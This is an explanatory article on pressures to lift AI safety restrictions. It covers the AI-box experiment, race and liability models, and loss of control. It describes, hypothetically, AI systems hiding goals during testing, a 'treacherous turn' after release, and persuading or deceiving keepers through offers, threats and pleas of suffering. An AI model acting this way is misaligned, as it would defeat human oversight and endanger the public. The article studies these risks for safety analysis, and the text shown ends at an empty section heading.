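# Pressure to Remove AI Safety Restrictions When a System Offers a Large Benefit

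## What AI safety restrictions are and who can lift them

An AI safety restriction, or safeguard, is any limit intended to prevent harm by controlling what an AI system may do, who may use it or what people must check first. Developers and governments restrict AI systems whose abilities could do serious damage, and the same abilities often make those systems valuable. Every restriction has a keeper, a person or body with the authority to lift it, such as a programmer or a national legislature. When a restricted system offers something people badly want, the keeper comes under pressure to lift the restriction and may do so before the evidence supports it.

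Suppose a company runs an AI system that designs medical treatments. The system has no internet connection and cannot operate laboratory equipment. A panel of human reviewers must approve each design before anyone makes or tests it. The company chose these limits because a system that can design a medicine might also design a pathogen, and because its engineers cannot be sure what goals the system acquired in training. The system then produces a design that appears to cure a common fatal disease. The company's scientists estimate that the treatment would save 50,000 lives a year, or about 137 a day. Patients' groups, investors and some of the reviewers ask the company to lift the restrictions so that the system can run its own experiments and deliver this treatment and others sooner.

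Their request combines two separate decisions, whether to use the design and whether to lift restrictions on the system. The panel could approve the design and send it to an ordinary laboratory staffed by people while keeping every restriction in place. Connecting the system to a network or a laboratory is a much larger step. The case for it depends on what the system would do with the connection, and the 50,000 lives are evidence only about the one design.

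The case is invented, but parts of it are close to current practice. On releasing its Mythos 5 model in June 2026, the American developer Anthropic reported that the model had sped up parts of its scientists' drug design work about tenfold. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, nearly half of the proteins designed by a later version bound to their targets in outside laboratory tests, compared with a typical rate of 10 to 15%. The company had also just previewed a standard that lets its models operate laboratory equipment directly.

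### The kinds of restriction and their keepers

The restrictions nearest to the model are refusals and filters. Developers train a model to decline certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers and block some of them. Anthropic sells Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, with classifiers that pass most questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The developer normally controls these restrictions and can retrain or retune a classifier at any time. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic changed one Fable 5 safeguard soon after launch, when users objected that it worked without telling them. Sometimes the customer controls the restrictions instead. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of the controls that AI providers offer, notes that OpenAI's toolkit for building AI agents supplies only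 the framework for guardrails, and that whoever builds the application writes the rules. That person can remove a rule by editing a few lines of code.

Access limits control who can use a model without changing the model itself. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted and only vetted organisations may use it. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the same arrangement for the November 2026 version, with separate verification programmes for security teams and life scientists. Under OpenAI's similar *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, the company reviews an institution's biosafety, security and intended use, and may then permit more detailed answers while still blocking anything associated with weapons. The staff who vet applicants lift the restrictions for one customer at a time.

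Human approval of actions is far easier to lift. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user for approval before most actions that change files, run commands or reach the network. When a request to run a command appears, the user can often lift this requirement by choosing "Yes, and switch to auto mode". A second AI model then reviews the actions, and the routine requests for approval stop. Auto mode is the default in recent versions, though an administrator can turn it off for a whole organisation. Anthropic warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety" and should not replace review of sensitive operations.

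Some restrictions are contract terms that bind the customer. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires anyone who uses its models for medical diagnosis or treatment advice to have a qualified person review the output, with authority to change it, before a patient relies on it. Lifting such a term requires a new agreement, which Anthropic may make with a government customer if it judges the remaining safeguards adequate. *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* gives the example of allowing selected agencies to analyze foreign intelligence while the bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance stay in force. A powerful customer can press for more. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) gives the company's account of a dispute in which the US Department of War did so.

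Company safety policies sit above these everyday controls. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires stronger safeguards at higher tiers of risk. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tested whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, found it more capable than Mythos 5 but short of the next tier, and kept the same safeguards. The company's leadership writes such a policy and can change it.

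Legal restrictions are the slowest to change because repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) cites California's Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to identify and report critical safety incidents, including loss of control over a system, and a European Union code of practice that treats loss of control as a risk developers must assess and mitigate. However, many laws give officials powers that they can use and withdraw quickly. In June 2026 the US government suspended foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on national security grounds. It restored some access through a letter from the Commerce Secretary (Fortune, 2026) and ended the controls after about three weeks (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026).

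The company in the medical case could have restrictions of all these kinds at once:

| Restriction in the medical case | Keeper | What lifting it takes |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that blocks designs for pathogens | The company's engineers | Retraining the filter or switching it off |
| No network or laboratory access | The head of the laboratory | A changed setting or a new cable |
| Human review of every design | The reviewers, and the manager they answer to | Approval without reading, or an order to stop reviewing |
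| A promise of human review in contracts with hospitals | The company and the hospitals | A signed amendment |
| A company policy that forbids autonomous experiments | The executives and the board | A decision at one meeting |
| A statute that requires approval before trials in patients | The regulator and the legislature | An official exemption or a new act |

A restriction high in this table does not depend on the ones below it, but lower restrictions often depend on higher ones. If a statute requires human review and the reviewers approve designs without reading them, the statute is still in force but no real review takes place. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a hazard analysis method from safety-critical engineering to AI. It describes control in similar layers, with operators at the bottom and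 managers, executives and regulators above them. Failures can start in any layer. For example, a regulator may set no usable limit, or an operator may have a sound limit but be unwilling to enforce it.

### Justified relaxation and premature removal

The people in charge of AI safety restrictions regularly lift them, and often they should. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the rules for what the biology filter should catch, got criticism from experts inside and outside the company, retrained the filter, and checked that it still caught requests that were harmful or had both good and bad uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the new version interrupted users about 85% less often on biology, though it still blocked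 professional drug development.

This is a plausible example of justified relaxation, which is lifting a restriction because evidence shows that the risk is lower, or the downside of waiting greater, than people had thought. The example is not certain, because the company that ran the checks also sells the model. Premature removal is lifting a restriction because of pressure, habit or deception, without evidence that would justify it. The two can look identical to outsiders, because in both cases whoever controls the restriction lifts it and gives reasons.

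A usable test is whether the keeper would decide the same way with full information, enough time and no stake in the benefit. Full information means the existing evidence and whatever further checks could add before the decision. It excludes knowledge of the future, because otherwise the result would depend only on how things turned out. Enough time means time to make those checks and think about the results. Having no stake means the keeper gains no profit, promotion or personal cure from lifting the restriction. An impartial keeper still gives full weight to the 50,000 lives a year at stake.

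*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) reaches similar conditions through a mathematical argument about the limits of output filters. It proves that for some policies, no program can block every forbidden output while allowing every permitted one. People therefore have to stay responsible for the result. The paper recommends that they have the information, time and authority to challenge outcomes or suspend use, which a token approval step does not give them.

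In the medical case, suppose the chief executive connects the system to a laboratory on the day of the discovery because the company will run out of money in three months. Her decision fails the test, because with secure funding and two months for outside experts to examine the system, she might well have refused, or allowed only a laboratory that cannot handle live viruses. The same decision could pass if a panel with no shares in the company made it after studying the question for those two months. Money is only one kind of stake. Barrett and colleagues describe keepers who know they should restrict a system but will not, because their organisation depends on it or because they have staked their reputations on the project. A stake can also push someone towards refusal. An official who would be blamed for an accident, but not for patients who die waiting, is not impartial either.

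Results are a poor guide to whether a keeper decided carefully or recklessly. Suppose that connecting the system to a laboratory carries a 5% chance of disaster. Nineteen companies in twenty could do it recklessly without anything going wrong, and each could point to its clean record. If ten companies did so independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40%. One of the ways control fails, according to Barrett and colleagues, is that authorities relax a rule after a period without accidents, even though the lack of accidents may have been luck. Harm can also follow when a careful keeper acts on good evidence, because a small risk is not zero. The two cases differ in the keeper's evidence and motives at the time of the decision, so anyone who wants to judge it later needs a record of both.

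### Why removal could be catastrophic

Lifting most restrictions too early would do limited damage. The much worse outcome people fear is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an international survey of the evidence, describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. The report names three conditions for this. The system must be capable of undermining control, it must have a propensity to use that capability harmfully, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Keepers have the most direct influence over the third condition. A system without network or laboratory access has few ways to act on a harmful propensity, so a keeper who grants that access may supply the one missing condition.

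Such a propensity could come from hidden aims. Training rewards behaviour, so a system may learn to behave as its developers wish while pursuing some other goal. Barrett and colleagues describe how a system that can tell a test from real use might behave well throughout testing and act on its own goal later. In the medical case, a working cure would be little evidence of trustworthiness, and no evidence at all if a deceptive system were equally likely to produce one. Experts cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* disagree about how likely such a system is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that systems will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch bad behaviour in time. In February 2026 the report judged that existing systems showed early signs of these capabilities, but below the level that loss of control would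 require. It also found that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, which makes good test results less reliable.

People can misuse an AI system even if the system has no hidden aims. Much of the knowledge used to cure disease can also be used to cause harm. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and notes that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect against. In one of Anthropic's tests, its models were better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. This skill is useful in gene therapy, where harmless viruses carry genes into the body, but it could also help someone design a dangerous virus. If the company in the medical case switched off its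 filter to speed up the search for cures, a malicious employee or a thief with a stolen password would have the same unfiltered system as the scientists.

A mistake is much more likely to stay small if the keeper can undo it. An engineer can switch a filter back on, but nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, once a developer has published them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks of such a release as spreading internationally and irreversibly, with safeguards that are relatively easy to remove. After publication, everyone with a copy is a keeper. A live virus that escapes from a laboratory, or a system that copies itself to outside computers, could be just as hard to recall. Deaths from delay are irreversible too, and if the treatment works, each month of waiting means about 4,200 more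 deaths. But a keeper who waits a month can still lift the restriction afterwards, using whatever that month's checks found, while a keeper who has taken an irreversible step can no longer change the decision.

People disagree about what the keepers of a restricted AI system would do if it offered a large benefit, and why. One view is that a sufficiently capable system will persuade its keepers to release it. Another is that they will remove the restrictions because of competition and profit, without the system having to persuade anyone. A third is that restrictions weaken gradually as people stop checking what has never gone wrong. A fourth is that lifting restrictions is often the right decision, because they withhold real benefits and the evidence often comes to favour lifting them.

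## The view that a capable system will persuade its keepers

The idea that an AI system might talk its way out of its restrictions arose as an objection to a safety plan known as boxing. Engineers would keep the system on sealed hardware, let it exchange text with a few people, and connect it to the outside world only once those people were convinced it was safe. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, which studied the risks of very advanced AI, argued that this plan secures the hardware but not the people. He wrote that a system that thinks faster and better than a human could probably take over a human mind through a text-only terminal, and the keeper would open the box because the system had made the keeper want to. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took a similar position in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines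 Destroy Humanity?*, a review of the book, quotes his remark that "human beings are not secure systems", least of all against a superintelligent persuader.

### The argument step by step

The argument runs as follows:

1. A restricted system is useful only if people act on its output.
2. Any output that people read and act on can also change what they believe and want.
3. A system much abler than its keepers can work out what would move them.
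4. Lifting the restriction may take only one keeper who gives way once.

If this is right, a restriction that keepers are free to lift lasts only until the system persuades one of them to lift it.

Hardly anyone disputes that a system must affect people to be useful. *Superintelligence 13*, a set of reading notes on Bostrom's chapter about control, lists this as a basic limit on boxing. However, keepers can restrict how much the system communicates. Bostrom considers an extreme case, described in a chapter summary from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), in which the system may answer only yes or no. Twenty such answers carry about as much information as four random letters. According to the summary, manipulation would be difficult under those conditions, but Bostrom still holds that any interaction with a person compromises the isolation. He also warns that physical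 containment makes a system less useful, which some sponsors may not tolerate.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that a more capable system can find what will persuade its keepers. According to *Superintelligence 8*, from the same series of notes, Bostrom counts social manipulation among the "superpowers" that would matter most to an AI seeking control of the world. Yudkowsky supports the claim in his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, where he writes that when people cannot think of any argument that would convince them, they simply have not found one yet. This is a fair warning against overconfidence, but it does not show that such an argument exists for every keeper, and where none exists, even a more capable system cannot find one.

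If one lapse is enough to lift the restriction, even a small daily risk adds up. Suppose a keeper talks to the system every day and has a one in a thousand chance of giving way each time. The chance of at least one lapse in a year is 1 − 0.999<sup>365</sup>, or about 31%. If ten keepers talk to the system daily and any of them can lift the restriction alone, the chance rises to about 97%. These figures unrealistically assume that the risk each day is the same regardless of what happened before, so they could be too high or too low. A keeper who has refused two hundred times may be unlikely ever to give way, but a system that remembers those refusals may also become more persuasive.

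The argument also depends on the system wanting the restriction lifted. Both a dangerous system and a harmless one that hoped to cure more people would have a reason to ask for this, so the keeper can learn little from the request about whether the system is dangerous.

Bostrom describes how a system might win its release without asking for it. In a scenario reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, earlier AI products have become safer as they became smarter, large industries depend on the technology, and the new system behaves better with each round of testing in isolation. The researchers conclude that they can release it, and the system, which cooperated only while it was weak, begins to pursue its own goals. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. He adds that a system might malfunction in some reassuring way and accept its own shutdown if it expected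 the engineers to trust a successor with similar goals more. Such a system persuades through its conduct, so a rule against talking to it would give no protection.

### Four means of influence

A system that talks to its keepers can influence them by offering something good if they lift a restriction, threatening something bad if they don't, giving them true and sufficient reasons, or deceiving them. A single message can combine these methods, for example by joining a real offer to a false account of the risks. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, gives several examples, including an offer of wealth to whoever frees the system, a claim that it needs outside resources to cure all diseases, and a claim that only it can prevent a catastrophe.

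Threats are probably the easiest form of persuasion to resist. A system that threatens its keepers gives them a reason to keep it confined, and while confined it can do little except withhold its work. Keepers can expose many deceptions by checking evidence that the system cannot tamper with. Sound arguments are harder to handle because keepers ought to be open to them, since any justified relaxation of the restrictions depends on people changing their minds for good reasons. But a keeper who understands the subject far less well than the system does may be unable to tell a sound argument from one that only seems sound.

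An offer of real benefit is harder to guard against than any of these. The offer can be true, and then checking it only strengthens the system's case. It also appeals to good motives. A company can try not to hire people who take bribes, but it cannot sensibly exclude people who care about patients. Refusal also harms identifiable people. In the medical case, the 137 people who die each day have names and families, whereas nobody can yet name the people an accident would kill. The offer also improves as the system becomes more dangerous, because the benefit and the danger come from the same skill.

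Counting lives does not settle whether to lift the restrictions. Suppose lifting them would bring a treatment of this value one year sooner, saving 50,000 people, but might also kill all 8 billion people alive. Lifting them would reduce expected deaths only if the chance of that were below 50,000 in 8 billion, or 1 in 160,000. Nobody can measure so small a risk for a new kind of system. The keeper has a decent estimate of the benefit but can only guess at the risk, so a system can persuade the keeper just by lowering that guess. A keeper who wants to refuse everything can also exploit the uncertainty, by always imagining a risk slightly above the threshold.

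A system can also plead on its own behalf by telling its keepers that it suffers under restriction. In the discussion below *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a report by a player who writes as Tuxedage, one reader suggests that people would respond to arguments against imprisoning an innocent being. Another agrees that locking up a computer copy of a human mind would be immoral. Like the offer of a cure, this plea may be true, it appeals to conscience, and refusing it may harm someone, in this case the system. The plea is much harder to check, because scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine feels anything, and a system trained on human writing could produce a moving plea either way. Even a true plea need not be a reason to grant network access, since keepers could pause the system or change its tasks instead.

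### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky devised a game for people who insisted that they could keep refusing to let an AI out. One person plays the AI and another the gatekeeper, and they talk in a private text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper may resist by logic, illogic, flat refusal or stepping out of character, but must keep talking. The AI player may lie, but wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not count. The gatekeeper decides alone, and the AI player supplies the results of any test on the imaginary AI. If the gatekeeper holds out, the AI player pays a small agreed sum. Neither player may reveal more than the outcome unless both consent. Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the first two games, which began with only the secrecy rule and the two-hour minimum.

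He won both of those games, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 with $10 at stake and against David McFadzean that July with $20. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning the first and losing the next two. He writes in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that he stopped because he did not like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

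Others have had mixed results too. Justin Corwin played the AI in 26 games with no time limit, against people he had approached himself. Bloom and Multicore record that he won many but not all. Tuxedage won one game as gatekeeper and one as the AI, and reported one earlier loss and two later ones. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, Datawitch describes being certain of winning, then giving in to a housemate after about four hours, with no money at stake.

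If these reports are honest, even one release refutes the claim that a person who has resolved to refuse cannot be persuaded through text alone. Yudkowsky explained on a mailing list in July 2002 that this was the claim he wanted to disprove. The games cannot show how often a keeper would give way. Three wins in five would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95% even if Yudkowsky's opponents had been a random sample. They were not, because his stated policy in 2002 was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine losing. He won his first two games but only one of the next three, which had higher stakes. This might mean that gatekeepers with more to lose resist better, but chance could also explain it. If three wins fell at random among five games, the first two would both be wins 30% of the time.

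Players may also report surprising results more often than dull ones. One reader of Datawitch's account, who had won as a gatekeeper, wondered how many others had won "predictably" and never mentioned it. Tuxedage considers a win for the AI player a statistical anomaly.

Most players keep their transcripts secret. Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that people would read the conversation, decide that it would not have convinced them, and conclude that they were safe. Datawitch adds that the conversation would have gone differently without privacy. But secrecy means outsiders can't rule out less interesting explanations. A gatekeeper might have taken a private payment, wanted the public to worry about AI, or not cared much about the result. Yudkowsky denies bribing anyone and writes that he "just did it the hard way". One of Datawitch's readers proposed that a trusted third party read each log and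 publish answers to a few such questions. Another person read the log of Tuxedage's win as the AI and confirmed that the game had followed the rules. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

After that win, someone asked SoundLogic, the gatekeeper who had given way, whether the decision still seemed right. After a fair bit of thought, SoundLogic said no, and described something like a phase that was too long to be a momentary lapse. A real keeper who changed a decision after a few days' thought would have failed the test of deciding the same way with enough time, and the system might already be connected by then.

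Real confinement would differ from the game in two ways, and nobody knows which matters more. Gatekeepers in the game may give in more easily than real keepers would, because they know there is no dangerous machine at the other end and risk at most some money and pride. But the AI player is an ordinary person with a few hours to spend, whereas a real system could talk to its keepers every working day for years.

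The rules also exclude any real benefit, because the AI player may not offer the gatekeeper anything outside the game. If a gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can say it has provided one, and both must treat it as delivered, but no patient recovers and nobody dies if the gatekeeper still refuses. Defenders of the persuasion view can point out that AI players have won without this advantage. The games can't be used to estimate how much more persuasive a real cure would make the AI. A real cure might even make it easier for the keeper to refuse, since a company that already has one working treatment from a confined system can hope to get more while keeping it confined.

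### Objections and replies

Keepers could refuse to listen. One of Tuxedage's readers compares persuading a keeper to persuading a two-year-old who hates you to eat vegetables. The child is far less intelligent but wins through stubbornness. A reader of Datawitch's account points to prisons, where staff resist inmates' persuasion every day. Stubbornness clearly works against some persuaders, but an inmate seldom has a cure to offer in exchange for release, and keepers who ignore everything the system produces lose the benefit they built it for.

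A narrower form of the objection is stronger. The company could pass the system's designs to its laboratory staff, discard any message addressed to people, and leave the decision about restrictions to someone who never reads the output. The system could then persuade only through the quality of its work. The offer of more cures would remain, however, and the designs themselves might be dangerous. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the AI player does not win if the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape, but a real system might need only that.

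Groups may also resist better than individuals. Yudkowsky's rules exclude committees, and he listed games with several gatekeepers as variants for others to try. If each of three keepers had an independent 10% chance of agreeing to release the system, and all three had to agree, the chance of release would be 0.1%. Their decisions probably wouldn't be independent, since all three would hear the same case and know of the same dying patients, and a keeper who agreed could try to persuade the other two. The track record of group decisions and waiting periods in other fields is a better guide than a chat game.

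A real company can also demand outside proof, such as a trial in a hospital that the system cannot reach. In the game, a gatekeeper cannot discover that the promised cure kills patients unless the AI player chooses that result. Yudkowsky justifies this on the grounds that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and disguise its thoughts. A hospital trial protects well against a false cure, but poorly against a system that offers a real cure and has hidden aims.

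Critics also doubt that greater intelligence brings unlimited persuasive power. *Superintelligence 8* includes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who questions whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a matching gain in power. Some keepers may hold commitments that no message would shift. The natural reply is that the system needs only enough power to persuade one keeper once. But then the outcome depends on who the keepers are and how they share the decision, as well as on the system's intelligence. Experiments can test this, and researchers have begun to measure how much current models can change people's minds.

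Others think keepers could correct a mistake afterwards. *Superintelligence 13* quotes the science writer Brian Clegg, who asks why people could not pull the plug, if necessary by shutting down the power station. It also quotes the technology writer Kevin Kelly, who expects engineers to reprogram any system whose decisions people dislike. But a person must decide to use either remedy, and a system that could persuade a keeper to lift a restriction could perhaps also persuade one to leave the power on.

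A more practical difficulty is that the argument assumes the system is confined. In 2002 Colin Hales objected that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would never have been confined. Yudkowsky mostly agreed, though he expected some people to propose training a system with outside exposure and confining it afterwards. Developers do now train models on vast amounts of human writing, but they have seldom confined them for long. OpenAI and Google needed no persuasion from their systems to give them internet access. Datawitch observes that both companies did so within a few months of launch, and one reader asks how else they would pay for their research.

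## The view that competition and profit will remove restrictions without persuasion

Some writers on AI risk think that ordinary business motives, such as the need to pay for research, are enough to end most restrictions. In their view, the system need not want its release or ask for it, because the people who stand to gain will press for it. In the medical case, these are the patients' groups, the investors and some of the reviewers. They would keep asking even if the company prevented the system from communicating with its keepers.

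### How its holders state it

An early statement of this view is *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Its first half describes a failure in which no AI system plots against anyone. Machine learning makes it easier to pursue goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crime, but helps less with goals they can't measure well, such as preventing crime. Companies and governments that rely on it do well by their own measures, and "people really will be getting richer for a while". Some states may see the danger and try to stop, but Christiano expects them to "rapidly fall behind economically and militarily". The second half adds systems that seek influence, which they first gain by being useful and looking harmless, but even these spread mainly because people want what they provide.

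*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the reasoning to the economy, culture and the state. It argues that humanity could lose control even if AI systems make no coordinated attempt to take it. As AI becomes faster and better than people at making business decisions, a company that keeps strict human oversight may become uncompetitive. According to the paper, those who resist the pressure "will eventually be displaced by those who do not".

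Competition can remove restrictions even if nobody who maintains them decides to drop them. Suppose the medical company spends a month reviewing each design while a rival spends a day. Hospitals switch to the rival, and the medical company shrinks or closes. Its managers never drop the review, but it covers a shrinking share of the industry's designs.

### The firm's calculation

Suppose that removing a safeguard would earn a company $1 billion and add a 0.1% chance of an accident costing the world $10 trillion. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, ten times the company's gain. But the company can lose at most its own value, say $500 billion, so its expected loss is only $0.5 billion. Its expected net gain is $0.5 billion, so it removes the safeguard. Its managers could make this choice even if they agreed with outside experts about the size of the risk.

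In general, let B be the company's gain, p the added chance of an accident, L the harm and V the company's value, with L larger than V. A company that cares only about money removes the safeguard whenever B is greater than pV. If nobody else benefits, removal is good for society only when B is greater than pL. Removal is therefore profitable but harmful whenever B is between pV and pL, which in this example is between $0.5 billion and $10 billion. The company would accept an added risk of up to 0.2% for its $1 billion gain, but society should accept no more than 0.01%.

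Removal may also benefit customers, which can change the conclusion. If patients' health gains were worth more than $9 billion, removal would be good for society as well as for the company.

The economist Steven Shavell analysed this gap in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A party is "judgment proof" if it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell points out that someone with $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. An electric utility with $100 million in assets may likewise build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Such parties engage in too many risky activities and take too little care. In Shavell's model, a party that must pay for any accident it causes takes no care at all if its assets are low enough, and more care as they grow. The medical company with three months' money left has few assets, and its owners have almost nothing left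 to lose, so almost any gain would be worth the risk to them.

Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing for any harm, so even one with assets well below the possible harm may find care worthwhile. But a court applying this rule has to decide what proper care is, which is hard for a new kind of system.

### The fear of being second

A rival can change the decision of a company that would otherwise keep its safeguard. Suppose the added risk is 0.4%. Removal now costs the company $2 billion in expected losses and still earns only $1 billion, so a company on its own would refuse. Now add a rival of the same size with the same choice. If one company removes its safeguard and the other does not, the one left behind loses $3 billion as customers and then investors desert it. If both remove their safeguards, neither gains on the other, and each bears its own $2 billion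 of risk. The company's expected results are:

| | Rival keeps its safeguard | Rival removes its safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps its safeguard | 0 | −$3 billion |
| Company removes its safeguard | −$1 billion | −$2 billion |

A company does best to keep its safeguard if it trusts its rival to do the same, but does better to remove it if it thinks the rival is more likely than not to remove its own. Two companies that fear each other can therefore both remove their safeguards, leaving each $2 billion worse off and the world with an expected loss of about $80 billion, although each would have preferred that both keep them. If going first earned more than $2 billion, trust would not help, because each company would gain by removing its safeguard whatever the other did.

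Young companies can realistically face a large penalty for being left behind. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that many AI startups worry much more about falling behind competitors than about a lawsuit over a rare catastrophe, since a startup that stalls can lose its backers and have to close or sell.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a more general model of the same fear. In it, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams.

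Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also brings an expected loss of ε/n, because the team wins one time in n and then runs the extra risk. The expected gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. When μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers these figures to zero and 60%.

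If the two teams at full enmity can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. Armstrong and his co-authors think real teams could reach such a result gradually, with each trimming its precautions slightly in response to the others.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the incentive to race into impatience for the payoff, disregard for the harm others would suffer, and the wish to beat competitors. Only the last needs a rival, so a monopoly would still have reasons to hurry. The paper also summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk of disaster is low but do not if it is high. If that is right, competition is most likely to make companies remove safeguards against dangers they believe to be small, and a company that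 underestimates a danger will race when it should not. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "Saviour's Trap", which arises when competitors differ in how safe they expect their own systems to be. A developer who thinks a rival's system would be more dangerous then has a safety reason, on top of any others, to get there first.

All these results depend on how people behave under such incentives. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a game in which two companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. The unsafe choice moves a company forward 1.5 steps instead of one and always yields more in that round, but each use raises the chance that the company loses everything at the end. Over the expected nine rounds, a company that always chose unsafe development would advance 13.5 steps, compared with nine for a rival that always chose safe development.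 Leading AI models went to extremes, while human players varied more. People with identical incentives evidently do not all make the same choice, so a race model's single equilibrium poorly predicts what any particular company will do.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

A government could forbid the removal even though the company would profit from it, but political pressure would mostly favor the company. Spread over 8 billion people, an expected loss of $10 billion comes to $1.25 each. Few people would write to a legislator over $1.25, and most would never hear of the risk. The company expects a net gain of $0.5 billion and could sensibly spend a large part of that on lobbying. It would also find allies easily, since patients who recover can thank the minister who approved the release, while a minister who prevents an accident by refusing gets no thanks.

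Like the company, a national government may count too little of the harm. Suppose a country has 4% of the world's people, the harm would fall evenly across the world, and the company's whole gain stays at home. A government that considers only its own citizens would weigh an expected loss of $0.4 billion against a gain of $1 billion and approve removing the restriction.

*From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* (2026), by the campaign group Privacy International, describes how states that had approached AI as regulators are increasingly acting as buyers and business partners. The British government has agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to improve public services, and the European Commission has launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion of investment in AI. Privacy International compares this to earlier state support for oil, tobacco and coal. A government that buys AI can demand looser terms for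 its own use, as the Pentagon did of Anthropic in 2026. These relationships create a conflict of interest, though an official who uses a system every day may learn its faults sooner than one who only regulates it.

Kulveit and colleagues expect the imbalance to grow. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can spend the profits on influencing policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy then brings them more profit. They add that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies, rather than on its citizens' work, would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

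### Growing dependence on the system

Restoring a restriction gets more expensive as people build on the system. Suppose the medical company lifts its restrictions for a gain of $1 billion, and hospitals spend five years reorganising around the results. Putting the restrictions back would now cost $20 billion in interrupted treatment and rebuilt laboratories. If the expected loss from leaving them off is still $10 billion, an impartial keeper would now leave them off, even though it would have been right to refuse to lift them at the start.

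Some of the dependence on AI arises before the system has taken over any work. Kulveit and colleagues call it "anticipatory disinvestment" when companies and workers stop developing skills they expect AI to replace. If universities train fewer medicinal chemists because they expect machines to design the drugs, hospitals lose their alternative to the machines. Christiano thinks a large effort to reduce this dependence might be so expensive that people would put it off until they had a clear warning.

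Risk can also grow while every safeguard stays in place. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) shows this with a formal model of AI in public administration, in which an authoritarian government may win office and use the automated procedures it inherits to dismantle democratic checks without openly breaking the law. An agency that relies on AI has to turn the law into standard tests that each action either passes or fails. The new government can then keep submitting new versions of a harmful action until one passes.

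In Peterson's simplest version, the chance that it succeeds is 1 − exp(−(a + bxy)). Here x is the scale on which the agency uses AI, y is how standardised its tests are, a is the vulnerability that would exist anyway, and b gets smaller as safeguards get stronger. If, for illustration, a is 0 and b is 1, the chance is about 9% when x and y are both 0.3 and about 30% when both are 0.6, even though the safeguards are equally strong in both cases.

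Pressure to modernise drives this increase. When budgets are tight, extra administrative capacity is worth more, so even an agency acting in good faith uses AI more widely. It then has to standardise its tests because it lacks the staff to examine every doubtful case by hand. Safeguards such as access controls, independent review and quick remedies tend to arrive late because they need new laws and staff. If the pressure later eases, a democratic government may undo some of the changes, but it stops once further repairs no longer seem worthwhile, which can happen before the risk is back to a safe level.

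Peterson models the abuse of public administration. The model shows what could happen under its assumptions, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens. The same mechanism could plausibly affect a restricted AI system. A panel that carefully reviews ten designs a month will miss far more problems if the company sends it a thousand, even though the rule requiring review has not changed.

### What pushes the other way

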